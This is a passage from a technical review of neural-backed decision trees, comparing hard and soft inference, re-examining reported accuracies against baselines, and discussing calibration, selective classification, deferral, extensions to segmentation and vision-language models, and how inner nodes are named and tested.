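Hard inference follows the most probable child at each node, so it cannot correct a mistake made higher in the tree. Soft inference picks the leaf with the highest path probability, so a confident decision low in the tree can outweigh an uncertain one above it.

### Two pictures in a four-leaf tree

Suppose the root separates animals from vehicles, the animals are cat and dog, and the vehicles are ship and plane. For a picture of a ship, the root gives animal 55% and vehicle 45%. The animal node gives cat and dog 50% each, while the vehicle node gives ship 95%. Hard inference takes the animal branch and then picks cat or dog, both of which are wrong. Soft inference gives ship 0.45 × 0.95 = 43% and cat and dog 0.55 × 0.5 = 28% each, so it correctly predicts ship. Wan and colleagues use a case like this to argue for soft inference.

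The same arithmetic can also spoil a correct answer. For a picture of a cat, suppose the root gives animal 60%, the animal node gives cat 60% and the vehicle node gives ship 95%. Hard inference correctly answers cat, but soft inference answers ship:

| Picture | Cat | Dog | Ship | Plane | Hard answer | Soft answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 27.5% | 27.5% | 42.8% | 2.3% | Cat or dog | Ship |
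| Cat | 36% | 24% | 38% | 2% | Cat | Ship |

If the probabilities are accurate, soft inference is still more likely to name the correct class for the second picture. Among many pictures with these probabilities, 38% would be ships and 36% cats. But 60% would be animals, so hard inference would more often choose the correct group. Someone who cares more about telling animals from vehicles than about naming the exact class may therefore prefer the hard answer.

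In this small tree, soft inference can overrule the root only if the root gives its preferred side a probability below two thirds. This is because the best leaf on the preferred side gets at least half of that side's probability, while a leaf on the other side gets at most all of its side's. In a deeper tree, soft inference can overrule even a fairly confident root, because the preferred side's probability can spread over many more leaves. Suppose the root gives animal 90%, and every path on that side then passes through four 50/50 decisions. Each of the 16 leaves there has a path probability of 5.6%. If the decisions leading to one leaf on the other side are all certain, that leaf gets the full 10% and wins.

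It can also fail to correct a confident mistake, as in the earlier example where a very low dog logit left cat with a probability of only 12%.

### Accuracy with hard and soft inference

Wan and colleagues report these test accuracies for networks trained with the tree supervision loss:

| Backbone | Dataset | Hard inference | Soft inference | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | CIFAR10 | 97.55% | 97.55% | 0.00 |
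| WideResNet | CIFAR100 | 82.21% | 82.97% | 0.76 |
| WideResNet | TinyImageNet | 64.39% | 67.72% | 3.33 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR10 | 94.50% | 94.82% | 0.32 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR100 | 74.29% | 77.09% | 2.80 |
| ResNet18 | TinyImageNet | 61.60% | 63.77% | 2.17 |

Soft inference never does worse, and it helps more on the datasets with 100 and 200 classes. This is consistent with soft inference tolerating uncertain decisions, because a larger tree has more uncertain decisions on each path.

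The ResNet18 rows may exaggerate the benefit. Their hard accuracies match the preprint's results for a constant tree-loss weight, whereas the 77.09% soft accuracy on CIFAR100 comes from a growing weight. If the hard accuracies do come from the older, constant-weight training, the corresponding soft accuracies are 94.76%, 74.92% and 62.74%. The benefit would then be only 0.26, 0.63 and 1.14 points, and most of the apparent gain on CIFAR100 would come from the training schedule.

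Comparing hard and soft inference on ResNet18 trained without any tree loss is cleaner, because there is no weight on that loss that could differ. Soft inference reaches 61.93% on CIFAR100 and 45.51% on TinyImageNet, compared with 57.63% and 39.57% for hard inference. On CIFAR10 the two are nearly equal. Soft inference therefore corrects many predictions when the tree's decisions are poor. But it recovers only about a quarter of the accuracy that hard inference loses relative to the flat softmax, so the decisions still need to be trained.

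These are all net figures. A gain of 2.8 points on CIFAR100's 10,000 test pictures could mean that 280 answers were corrected and none made wrong, or that 600 were corrected and 320 made wrong. If Wan and colleagues' explanation is right, the corrected pictures should be those with uncertain early decisions, but this can't be confirmed from net figures. One could test it by grouping the pictures by the root's confidence and counting the answers corrected and made wrong in each group.

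### What soft inference costs the explanation

With hard inference, the path fully explains how the tree reached its answer, but with soft inference, the chosen leaf may lie off the path of most probable choices. For the picture of the ship, the explanation would read "vehicle (45%), then ship (95%)". The tree took the less probable branch because the ship leaf had a higher path probability than the cat or dog leaf, which the displayed path leaves out. In a tree with 100 classes, the prediction depends on comparing 100 path probabilities.

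Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán consider soft trees black boxes because an input follows every path and uses every parameter. In their view, this makes a soft tree more like a neural network than a tree. An NBDT needs all the logits anyway, so the extra computation matters little, but the objection about transparency is harder to dismiss.

This point applies less strongly to an NBDT than to the soft trees that Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán consider, which average the predictions of all their leaves. An NBDT picks one leaf, and that leaf is often also the hard answer. The two must agree whenever the winning path's probability is above 50%, because a product of probabilities can exceed 50% only if every factor does, so each step on that path was the most probable choice. An interface could show a single path in these cases and add the competing paths in the others. Wan and colleagues do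 not report how often the hard and soft answers differ.

Another approach is to let a fine classifier overrule a coarse one only under fixed conditions. In *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026), the fine answer's group replaces the coarse answer only if the fine classifier's confidence reaches one threshold and the coarse classifier's falls below another. If both confidences are low, the coarse answer stands. Setting both thresholds to 0.5 gave the best balance between accuracy and consistency. The rule would not transfer directly to an NBDT, because a class in an NBDT can never be more probable than its group, so the rule would never apply with both thresholds at 0.5.

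Training can also reduce the number of paths that matter. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues, 2024) penalizes a soft tree for spreading one example evenly over many leaves. An NBDT needs this less, because the tree supervision loss already pushes each picture's probability towards one particular leaf.

### Turning a soft tree into a hard one

The obvious way to send each input down a single path again is to train with soft decisions and switch to hard ones afterwards. Researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán write that it "degrades the accuracy considerably" and works worse than training a hard tree directly, but they give no figures. Zeng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *From Soft Trees to Hard Trees*, say that hardening works well in practice for classification but causes problems in regression, where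 the model predicts a quantity instead of a class.

Their own experiments cover only regression on two toy problems: a step function with four pieces and a cubic curve. On the step function, the soft tree's error mostly fell during training, while the error of its hardened version rose after about 20,000 steps and dropped sharply after about 30,000. Improving the soft tree could therefore make its hardened version worse. Making the splits steeper narrowed the gap between the two versions but made the soft tree harder to train. For hard inference, it is therefore better to choose among saved versions of a network by their hard accuracy.

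Hehn and Hamprecht (2017), in *End-to-end Learning of Deterministic Decision Trees*, gradually make the splits steeper during training. They multiply the score at each node by a factor that starts at 1 and grows by 0.1 after every pass through the data. A score of 0.5 sends an input right with a probability of 62% at first and 95% after 50 passes. By the end of training, the soft tree behaves much like the hard tree used for prediction. On MNIST, their hard oblique trees were more accurate than those of earlier methods at every depth. With a small convolutional network in each node and at most ten leaves, a hard tree reached 98.2% accuracy. They do not report the soft accuracy of the same trees, so the loss in accuracy from switching to the hard tree is unknown.

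The NBDT results show how much hardening reduces accuracy. With ten classes, the drop is a third of a percentage point or less. With 200 classes, it is two or three points in the published table, and almost six without the tree loss. Hardening has little effect on accuracy when most decisions are already nearly certain, which may explain why opinions about it differ.

Multiplying all of an NBDT's logits by the same number greater than 1 leaves the hard answer unchanged but moves the probabilities at each node closer to 0 or 1, so the soft answer approaches the hard one. For the picture of the cat, doubling the logits squares the odds at each node. Cat then gets 48% and ship 31%, so soft inference gives the correct answer. In a flat softmax, this scaling would not change the most probable class. Because the scale can change an NBDT's soft accuracy, it would be worth tuning on held-out data.

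### Path entropy and ambiguous labels

The individual decisions contain information that the final probability does not. A class might have a path probability of 50% because one decision was evenly split and the others were certain, or because every decision was slightly uncertain. Wan and colleagues distinguish these cases using a quantity they call path entropy.

The entropy of a decision measures how evenly it divides the probability. For a choice between two children, it is 1 bit at 50:50, 0.24 bits at 96:4 and zero when one child gets all the probability. Path entropy is the difference between the largest and smallest entropy among the decisions on a path. A path with probabilities of 99%, 50% and 99% has a path entropy of 0.92 bits, because a 99:1 split has an entropy of 0.08 bits. A path with 60% at every node has a path entropy of zero, although every decision on it is uncertain.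 A high path entropy therefore suggests that the network is uncertain about a particular choice between two options, rather than about every decision.

An uncertain decision could help to identify pictures whose label is ambiguous, such as a photograph that contains two animals of different classes. In Wan and colleagues' examples, the node that chose between the two plausible classes gave its choice a probability of only 30% to 50%, while the other decisions were at least 96% certain. An ordinary ResNet18 gave one of the classes a high probability, with no sign of the conflict.

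They then searched ImageNet's validation pictures using models trained on TinyImageNet. For the ordinary network, they looked for pictures where it split the probability evenly between the top two classes and gave little to the rest. Half of these pictures belonged to classes the network had been trained on, such as bee, orange and banana, and were not visibly ambiguous. Of the pictures with the highest path entropy, half contained two objects, either of which could have been the labeled one.

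The evidence is a small set of selected pictures. Wan and colleagues do not report how many of the top thousand pictures by path entropy have ambiguous labels, or how many would in a random sample. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes and the models could predict only 200, so some pictures could have high path entropy because they show objects outside those 200 classes. Path entropy looks useful for deciding which labels a person should check first, but these pictures don't show that it finds ambiguous labels more reliably than other measures of uncertainty.

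### Stopping before the leaf

A tree can also answer "animal" when it can't tell which animal. Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, count an answer as correct if it is the true class or any group that contains it. Answering with the root would then always be correct but useless, so they reward specific answers. The reward for node v is the information it provides:

r(v) = log₂(number of classes) − log₂(number of classes below v)

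In the four-leaf tree, a class is worth 2 bits, animal or vehicle 1 bit, and the root nothing. Their algorithm, DARTS, chooses the node with the highest value of

(r(v) + λ) · p(v)

where p(v) is the probability that the picture belongs to v. A larger λ favours safer answers, and DARTS searches for the λ that just meets a target accuracy. For the picture of the cat, the best candidates score as follows:

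| λ | Ship (38%) | Animal (60%) | Root (100%) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Ship |
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Animal |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.80 | 2.00 | Root |

With λ = 1, the answer is less specific but correct, which neither form of leaf-only inference could offer.

Deng and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet classes, with classifiers that were only 41.5% accurate when they had to name a class for every picture. At 90% accuracy, DARTS named a class for 28% of pictures, gave a broader group for 55% and gave only the root for 17%. With a modern network, the same method would name a class for far more pictures.

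On a smaller problem with 57 classes, DARTS gave more correct information at the same accuracy than the simplest rule for a tree, which is to follow the most probable branch and stop when no child reaches a fixed threshold. One weakness of this rule is that it checks each decision separately, so three decisions at 75% all pass a threshold of 70%, although the path probability has fallen to 42%. A threshold on the path probability avoids this. DARTS worked equally well whether its probabilities came from adding up classes or from multiplying decisions down a tree, which is encouraging for an NBDT.

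The climbing rule in *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) instead starts at the most probable class and moves up the tree until it reaches a node whose probability meets a threshold. If three kinds of malignant tumour each have a probability of 33%, the rule can return "malignant" with 99% confidence, whereas a classifier that must name the exact type or abstain could only name one with 33% confidence or abstain.

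Coverage measures how specific an answer is. It is 1 for a single class, 0 for the root and, in the four-leaf tree, 0.5 for animal. One vision transformer was wrong 13% of the time at full coverage and 4% at a coverage of 0.8. Across 1,115 ImageNet models, climbing the tree reduced the area under the error-coverage curve by about 15% on average, compared with either naming a class or abstaining. Picking the most specific node above the threshold reduced it by only 7%.

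However, climbing can miss a good answer. For the cat picture and a 50% threshold, it starts at ship (38%), moves to vehicle (40%) and ends at the root. Working down from the root would have stopped at animal (60%). Goren and colleagues suggest that climbing does well because most models learn to predict individual classes, so the most probable class is a good starting point. An NBDT also learns the broad decisions, so working down might suit it better.

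Goren and colleagues used only models with ordinary output layers. They computed a group's probability by adding up the softmax probabilities of its classes, so a model can stop early at a group without having a tree head. To show that its tree head helps, an NBDT would have to give more accurate or more specific answers than the same backbone with a flat softmax and the same hierarchy.

### Handing difficult cases to another model

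If a broad answer is not good enough, a tree can pass the image to another model. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequence of small trees in which each leaf either predicts a class or defers to the next tree. Inputs that the last tree defers go to a black-box model, usually XGBoost, a large ensemble of trees. Training penalizes mistakes, extra splits and deferrals, so a tree defers only where the other model helps enough to outweigh the deferral penalty.

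On each of 25 tabular datasets, deferring about 40% of cases to the black box was enough to come within two percentage points of XGBoost's accuracy. Earlier methods had to defer most cases on at least some datasets. At that 40% rate, most predictions came with a short set of rules, but the deferred cases were the difficult ones, where an explanation may matter most. Heile and colleagues also warn that a model may defer cases where the black box has merely overfitted. In some tests, the black box's error on deferred cases was more than ten times the simple model's error on the rest.

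An NBDT could use its hard path when the path probability is high and pass other images to a stronger network or a person. Its own flat softmax would be a convenient second model but a weak safeguard, because it uses the same features and would share many of the tree's mistakes. The results on tabular data do not show how many images an NBDT would need to pass on.

### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

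Fixed confidence thresholds are easiest to interpret when the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is difficult in a tree because multiplying the probabilities along a path compounds their errors. If a path has seven decisions that are each correct 97% of the time but assigned a probability of 95%, the path probability is 70% when it should be 81%, so a two-point error at each node becomes an 11-point error at the leaf.

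Leathart, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks*, found this effect in trees with a separate two-way classifier at each node. They trained a tree on a dataset with 1,000 kinds of object and measured its calibration at increasing depths. The individual classifiers were well calibrated, but the tree as a whole became more underconfident with depth, and its calibration error grew roughly in proportion to depth.

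Vector scaling, which adjusts the final score of each class with two learned numbers, removed most of the error. It also raised accuracy on that dataset from 27.4% to 33.1%, but on a set of ImageNet pictures it lowered accuracy from 6.3% to 5.3% even as it improved the probabilities. Such a correction should therefore be checked for its effect on both accuracy and calibration.

An NBDT may behave differently because Leathart and colleagues divided the classes at random and trained each node separately, while the tree supervision loss trains all the decisions together and penalizes errors in the product of their probabilities. Modern networks can also be poorly calibrated for reasons unrelated to trees. Leathart and colleagues' result is a good reason to test an NBDT's calibration, but it isn't enough to predict whether the probabilities will be too low or too high.

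No published study appears to have tested the calibration of NBDTs or how their accuracy changes with coverage. Wan and colleagues report only accuracy for their two inference modes. These tests would need no new training, since the same network can make hard, soft and flat predictions for the same pictures.

Labelled examples can provide a threshold even when the probabilities are poorly calibrated. For each example in a held-out set, Goren and colleagues find the lowest threshold at which the answer becomes correct, then sort these values from lowest to highest. With 999 examples and a target accuracy of 95%, they use the 950th value as the threshold. In their experiments with 5,000 examples, the average accuracy missed this target by 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.69 for DARTS. Better probabilities would still allow more specific answers.

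Its guarantee assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the held-out examples. A different camera, bad weather or image noise could break that assumption, and there appears to be no published test of an NBDT's confidence on such pictures. If the change caused the root to assign high probability to the wrong branch, soft inference would be unlikely to correct the mistake, and the wrong prediction might still pass a threshold chosen on clean pictures.

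## Measuring whether accuracy survives

Wan and colleagues claim that an NBDT classifies about as well as the network it comes from. But two things change between that network and the NBDT: the network trains with an extra loss, and it then predicts through a tree. Separating the two effects takes three accuracies on the same test pictures:

- The original network, trained normally and used with a flat softmax.
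- The flat readout, which is the network after training with the tree supervision loss, but still used with a flat softmax.
- The tree, which is the same retrained network predicting through its hierarchy.

Subtracting the original network's accuracy from the flat readout's gives the effect of the training loss. Subtracting the flat readout's accuracy from the tree's gives the effect of using the tree to make decisions. The flat readout needs no extra training.

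The original network should also get as much training as the NBDT. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned their WideResNets, so those NBDTs trained for more epochs than the original networks. Fine-tuning the original network for the same number of extra epochs with the ordinary loss would show how much the added training contributed to accuracy.

### The tree against the original network

Wan and colleagues report these accuracies, using soft inference for the tree:

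| Dataset | Backbone | Original network | Tree | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 94.97% | 94.82% | −0.15 |
| CIFAR10 | WideResNet | 97.62% | 97.55% | −0.07 |
| CIFAR100 | ResNet18 | 75.92% | 77.09% | +1.17 |
| CIFAR100 | WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.97% | +0.88 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 64.13% | 64.23% | +0.10 |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | 67.65% | 67.72% | +0.07 |
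| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 60.76% | 61.26% | +0.50 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 77.23% | 76.60% | −0.63 |

The differentiable tree never loses more than two thirds of a point of accuracy. The classic tree, using the same ResNet18 features, loses more than 11 points on CIFAR100.

Most of the differences are too small to show which model is better. The WideResNet tree got seven fewer images right than the original network on CIFAR10 and seven more on TinyImageNet, each of which has 10,000 test images.

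The more often only one of the two models is right, the larger the difference in accuracy must be to distinguish it from chance. If only the tree is right on b pictures and only the original network is right on c, out of n, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n. If b + c were 1,000 and n were 10,000, the standard error would be 0.32 percentage points, and a difference would have to exceed about 0.6 points before chance in the choice of test pictures became an unlikely explanation. Both gains on CIFAR100 exceed that threshold, but none of the differences on CIFAR10 or TinyImageNet do. Wan and colleagues report only total accuracies, so the actual value of b + c is unknown.

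This calculation also leaves out the randomness of training. Two runs of the same network from different seeds rarely reach exactly the same accuracy, and the published figures don't include the spread across seeds. The ResNet18 tree's accuracy on TinyImageNet is given as 64.23% in the main text and 63.77% in an appendix. The first figure means it classified ten more pictures correctly than the original network, and the second means 36 fewer. If the two figures come from separate runs, the difference between those runs is larger than four of the eight differences in the table.

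### What the flat readout shows

For CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, Wan and colleagues also measured the flat readout:

| Dataset and backbone | Original network | Flat readout | Tree | Effect of the loss | Effect of deciding by tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, ResNet18 | 75.92% | 76.96% | 77.09% | +1.04 | +0.13 |
| CIFAR100, WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.87% | 82.97% | +0.78 | +0.10 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 64.13% | 66.55% | 64.23% | +2.42 | −2.32 |
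| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 67.65% | 68.51% | 67.72% | +0.86 | −0.79 |

On CIFAR100, the network keeps nearly nine tenths of the tree's accuracy gain when it predicts with its flat layer. On TinyImageNet, training with the tree loss makes the network more accurate, but predicting through the tree loses almost all of that improvement. If the appendix's figure of 63.77% is used for the ResNet18 tree, the tree is 2.78 points less accurate than the same network's flat layer, rather than 2.32.

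The NBDT therefore appears to lose no accuracy on TinyImageNet only because it is compared with a network trained without the tree loss. When a network is trained with that loss, its flat layer reaches 66.55% accuracy and the tree reaches 64.23%, so getting a decision path to inspect lowers accuracy by 2.32 percentage points. For accuracy alone, the better choice is to train with the tree loss and predict with the flat layer.

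These figures don't show why the loss helps. The network may learn something from the hierarchy about how classes relate, or the extra term may simply act as a regularizer, in which case a tree with shuffled classes might help just as much. WideResNet's improvement could also come from the additional epochs.

A network can make similar gains without predicting through a tree. In *Language Model as Visual Explainer*, Yang and Wang (2024) ask a language model to list each class's visual attributes, such as a dog's furry tail, as a tree, and collect pictures of each attribute. They run the training images through the network and match each image's features to the closest attributes, which gives every image a path in its class's tree. Then they fine-tune the network, which still predicts with its flat layer, for up to 50 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy plus a loss that pulls together the features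 of images with similar paths. ResNet18 rose from 75.92% to 77.33% on CIFAR100, slightly above the NBDT's 77.09%, and from 94.97% to 95.14% on CIFAR10. Here too, some of the gain could come from the longer training.

### How strong the baselines are

The ResNet18 result on ImageNet has a weak baseline. PyTorch distributes a ResNet18, trained with what it describes as a simple recipe, that reaches 69.76% accuracy. Wan and colleagues' original network reached 60.76%, nine points lower. Their NBDT scored half a point higher than that network, but an undertrained network has more room to improve, and the extra loss may have produced a gain that a better training recipe would have produced anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the tree would affect a well-trained ResNet18.

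The results in Yang and Wang's comparison table are less favourable. On ImageNet, ResNet18 reaches 69.76% and an NBDT with the same backbone reaches 65.27%. The NBDT therefore loses 4.5 points and is only 1.8 points better than a classic decision tree on the network's features. Their CIFAR figures for the NBDT are identical to the original ones, so they add no new evidence, but the ImageNet figure differs from Wan and colleagues' 61.26% and presumably comes from another run. Yang and Wang do not describe in the main text how they trained that tree. If they skipped or shortened the training with the tree loss, a drop of this size would not be surprising. This is the only figure for an NBDT on a ResNet18 of normal strength, and a proper replication is more important here than for any other result in this section.

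The EfficientNet comparison is sounder because its baseline is much stronger, but the tree's accuracy changed between versions of the work. *Sample Neural-Backed Decision Trees Integration with pytorch-image-models*, the project's code page, lists 75.30% for the tree and the same 77.23% for the network, a deficit of 1.93 points. In the final paper, the deficit is 0.63 points. The change from a constant to a growing tree weight is a likely cause, given how much it helped on smaller datasets. Even the best ImageNet result therefore depends on tuning, and a first attempt may well be closer to two points below the network.

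On CIFAR100, the training recipe affects accuracy more than the tree does. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026), a paper about a different interpretable network, trains ResNet-18 for reference with a minimal recipe, which gives 73.96%, and a standard one, which gives 77.31%. Wan and colleagues' original network reaches 75.92%, and their NBDT reaches 77.09%, slightly below the plain network trained with the standard recipe. On CIFAR10, the standard recipe gives 94.89%, almost the same as Wan and colleagues' baseline of 94.97%, so that baseline is sound. It is unknown whether the tree loss would still add a point to a network that starts at 77.31%.

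### Rival trees and their backbones

Comparisons with other tree models need even more care, because the backbone usually changes along with the tree. The strongest earlier competitor on ImageNet was NofE, a tree of specialised networks, with 61.29% accuracy. On Wan and colleagues' code page, the NBDT is about 14 points ahead of NofE, and the final version is about 15 ahead. But NofE used AlexNet, from 2012, while the NBDT used EfficientNet, from 2019. EfficientNet with an ordinary output layer beats NofE by 16 points, so the newer backbone can account for the whole lead. A fairer comparison would measure how much accuracy each tree gains or loses relative to its own backbone with an ordinary output layer.

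Comparisons on a shared backbone avoid this problem. In Yang and Wang's table, the deep neural decision forest of Kontschieder and colleagues reached 94.32% on CIFAR10 and 67.18% on CIFAR100 with ResNet18. The NBDT is half a point better on CIFAR10, which has ten classes, and almost ten points better on CIFAR100, which has 100. This gap is much stronger evidence for the NBDT's design than its ImageNet lead, and it fits the earlier finding that other trees lose accuracy quickly as the number of classes grows.

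### Replications and uses outside image classification

Kang and Lin's work is the closest thing to an independent replication. They used the NBDT's decisions and training, but built their trees from which classes a network confuses. Their trees were more accurate than Wan and colleagues' original networks in all four cases, by 0.06 points on CIFAR10 and 0.24 on CIFAR100 with ResNet18, and by 0.09 and 1.13 with WideResNet. Three of these differences are too small to count as improvements, but a second group's trees at least matched the original networks, which supports the claim that the trees preserve accuracy on these two datasets.

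The picture is less favourable in segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. Wan, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *SegNBDT*, extend the NBDT to this task. A segmentation network usually ends in a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear layer separately at each position in the image. It therefore has one weight vector per class, and the clustering and averaging work as before. Their base network was HRNetV2, a leading segmentation network at the time, in a small and a large version:

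| Dataset and network size | Original network | Tree | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, small | 70.3% | 67.53% | −2.8 |
| Cityscapes, large | 81.12% | 79.01% | −2.11 |
| Pascal-Context, large | 52.54% | 49.12% | −3.42 |
| Look Into Person, large | 55.37% | 51.64% | −3.73 |

The tree lost two to four points every time. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, has only 19, far fewer than CIFAR100, where the tree gained. Class frequency may play a part. Vegetation covers 17% of the pixels in Cityscapes and motorcycles 0.08%, whereas the CIFAR datasets have equal numbers of pictures in each class. Averaging logits gives a rare class as much influence on its group's score as a common one. This is only a guess. A flat readout of the retrained network would at least show whether the training loss or the tree caused the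 drop.

In *Me-NDT*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to brain scans that may show several types of bleeding at once. They drew the tree by hand from anatomy, with three types of bleeding under "brain tissue" and two under "near the skull". Each node is its own trained layer instead of an average of class weights, so the method is related to the NBDT but does not test it. One loss trains each node separately, and another trains the product of the parent's and child's probabilities.

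Fu and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which trains and tests the model on five different divisions of the data. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found. VGG16 scored 0.797 with 134 million parameters, and the tree version scored 0.805 with 16.6 million. Most of VGG16's parameters are in its large fully connected layers, so the tree evidently replaced those layers and not only the output layer. The small improvement could come from the tree or from removing layers that were too large for the data. Comparing the tree with a single linear layer on the same shortened backbone would distinguish these explanations. In their abstract, Fu and colleagues also report better results than all baselines on chest radiographs.

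There is even less of this work on graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules. In *From GNNs to Trees*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe neural trees as largely unexplored in this area and propose one whose nodes are simplified versions of the input graph. Averaged over three runs, it was more accurate than five ordinary graph networks on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, a set of enzymes, the tree reached 58.66% and the best ordinary network 61.01%. The tree's levels represent degrees of detail, not groups of classes, and a classifier at the end of the chosen path makes the prediction. The result shows that a tree-shaped graph network can compete on accuracy, but not how accurate a graph network would be if an NBDT replaced its output layer.

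### Stepwise questions for vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, allow a different test of stepwise classification. In *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting a class from the same model. In the flat version, the prompt lists all the classes and asks the model to pick one. In the tree version, the model answers one question at a time. Each answer determines the next question, and the model can't go back to change an earlier answer. Each question is a new request that includes the full picture.

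A language model wrote the trees and a person corrected them. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025), which uses the same approach, includes part of its tree for German traffic signs. The question at the root is what main shape the sign has. If it is a triangle, the next question is whether it contains an exclamation mark. If it doesn't, the next is whether it shows a left curve.

Mesabah and colleagues tested three models on 850 to 1,000 pictures per dataset. These are the results for prompts without added descriptions of the classes or the picture:

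| Dataset | Classes | Pictures | GPT-4o, flat and tree | Qwen-VL Max, flat and tree | LLaMA-3.2 11B, flat and tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 901 | 71.14%, 57.71% | 47.06%, 24.64% | 37.07%, 33.19% |
| MNIST | 10 | 1,000 | 91.50%, 34.60% | 94.40%, 29.30% | 59.30%, 7.70% |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 1,000 | 87.90%, 76.00% | 77.60%, 56.60% | 36.70%, 16.40% |
| MSCOCO | 90 | 850 | 72.82%, 46.71% | 74.82%, 39.65% | 23.76%, 3.65% |

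The tree lost to the flat prompt in all 12 pairings, by 3.9 to 65.1 points, and all 12 confidence intervals favour the flat prompt. The tree also needed 2.5 to 6.3 times as many requests per picture. Much of the loss comes from errors compounding over successive questions. In a small check on CIFAR10, GPT-4o answered 92.3% of individual questions correctly. At that rate, three answers in a row would all be correct 79% of the time, and four 73% of the time. The tree's measured accuracy was 76%.

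Many of the errors arise in recognising what is in the image rather than in answering questions about the class. When Mesabah and colleagues gave GPT-4o the name of the class instead of the picture, its answers to the same questions were 9.5 points more accurate on average. The gap was 13.8 points for Qwen-VL Max and 12.6 for LLaMA. Automatic parsing of the answers, especially LLaMA's, also accounts for some of the measured loss, but more tolerant parsing raised the tree's average accuracy on CIFAR10 only from 49.7% to 53.5%.

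The count of 12 out of 12 leaves out an exception. When the prompts included descriptions of the classes and the picture, Qwen-VL Max reached 52.28% on traffic signs with the tree, better than with either flat prompt. With GPT-4o, the tree also beat the flat prompt with descriptions on traffic signs, but not the plain flat prompt. In other cases, adding descriptions made the tree less accurate.

These trees differ from an NBDT in that the vision-language models were not trained to answer the questions, the questions came from outside the model, and a single wrong answer was final. The nearest equivalent, an NBDT without the tree loss under hard inference, lost only about half a point of accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 12 to 21 points here, so deciding in steps does not by itself explain the losses. An NBDT's tree is built from the network's own class weights and uses distinctions the network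 already makes, while a question about the number of loops in a digit may require a distinction that the model makes badly.

Mesabah and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that gives no written answers and instead scores each class by comparing a vector for the picture with a vector for the class name. A method called CHiLS used the top branches of their trees as superclasses. It lowered CLIP's accuracy from 89.0% to 79.0% on CIFAR10 and from 69.6% to 66.9% on MSCOCO, and raised it from 18.9% to 19.8% on traffic signs. An untrained hierarchy therefore reduced accuracy on two of the three datasets even without written answers. The models in the study are not recent, since GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.2 both date from 2024, and Mesabah and colleagues recommend testing soft routing and backtracking before giving up on hierarchies.

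### Larger networks and more classes

The largest published test of an NBDT used 1,000 classes, and its better backbone, EfficientNet-ES, is a small network for low-power devices. No published study appears to have tried an NBDT on a large vision transformer or on a language model's output layer, which scores tens of thousands of word fragments. CLIP would be a natural candidate, because its class vectors could be clustered and averaged like the rows of a final linear layer.

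More classes make the task harder in two ways. A balanced binary tree over 1,000 classes needs about ten decisions, so hard inference can reach 77% accuracy only if each decision on the path is right about 97.4% of the time. With 20,000 classes and 15 decisions, each must be right about 98.3% of the time. Averaging also reduces each class's influence near the root. If a child of the root has five classes below it, raising one logit by 5 raises the child's score by 1, but with 500 classes the score rises by only 0.01. EfficientNet lost only 0.63 points of accuracy on ImageNet, which shows that training can largely compensate for these effects at 1,000 classes.

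## Checking what the inner nodes have learned

An NBDT can match its network's accuracy even if its inner nodes do not separate the concepts their labels suggest. An explanation such as "animal, then mammal, then cat" helps only if the first node responds to animals. Wan and colleagues therefore tested several nodes on pictures outside the training set and compared the results with those of an ordinary network.

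### How a node gets its name

Clustering groups classes but does not name the groups. Wan and colleagues take the names from WordNet. For each inner node, they choose the most specific WordNet ancestor that all its leaves share. Dog and cat share both "mammal" and "living thing", so their parent node is named "mammal".

This procedure uses only the leaf labels, so it would give the same name to any node with the same leaves, whatever the network had learned. It would even name every node in a tree with shuffled classes. One misplaced leaf can make a name so broad that it is almost useless. In the ResNet10 tree that groups frog, cat and airplane, the closest shared ancestor of the three classes is about as broad as "object".

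WordNet also has no concept for many of the features that make pictures look alike. Wan and colleagues give as examples pencil and wire, which are both cylindrical, and fish and boat, which are both found in water. Their CIFAR100 tree contains many such groups, and they suggest names like "cylindrical" and "blue background" for some of them. Other groups may have no good name. Li and colleagues note that an inner node can represent a superclass with no semantic meaning.

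Because the procedure names each node separately, the names of two siblings can overlap. One CIFAR10 node has children named "placental" and "vertebrate", although every placental mammal is a vertebrate. These names would arise if one child held cat, dog, deer and horse and the other held bird and frog. The name "vertebrate" is then misleading unless the reader knows the other child's name.

### The four-step test

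Wan and colleagues treat a name as a hypothesis and test it as follows:

1. State what the node might separate, such as animals from vehicles. The hypothesis can come from WordNet or from looking at the leaves.
2. Collect pictures of new classes that fit the hypothesis. An elephant, for example, is an animal that CIFAR10 does not include.
3. Pass each picture through the node and note which child it chooses.
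4. Calculate the percentage of pictures that go to the expected child. If it is low, try another hypothesis.

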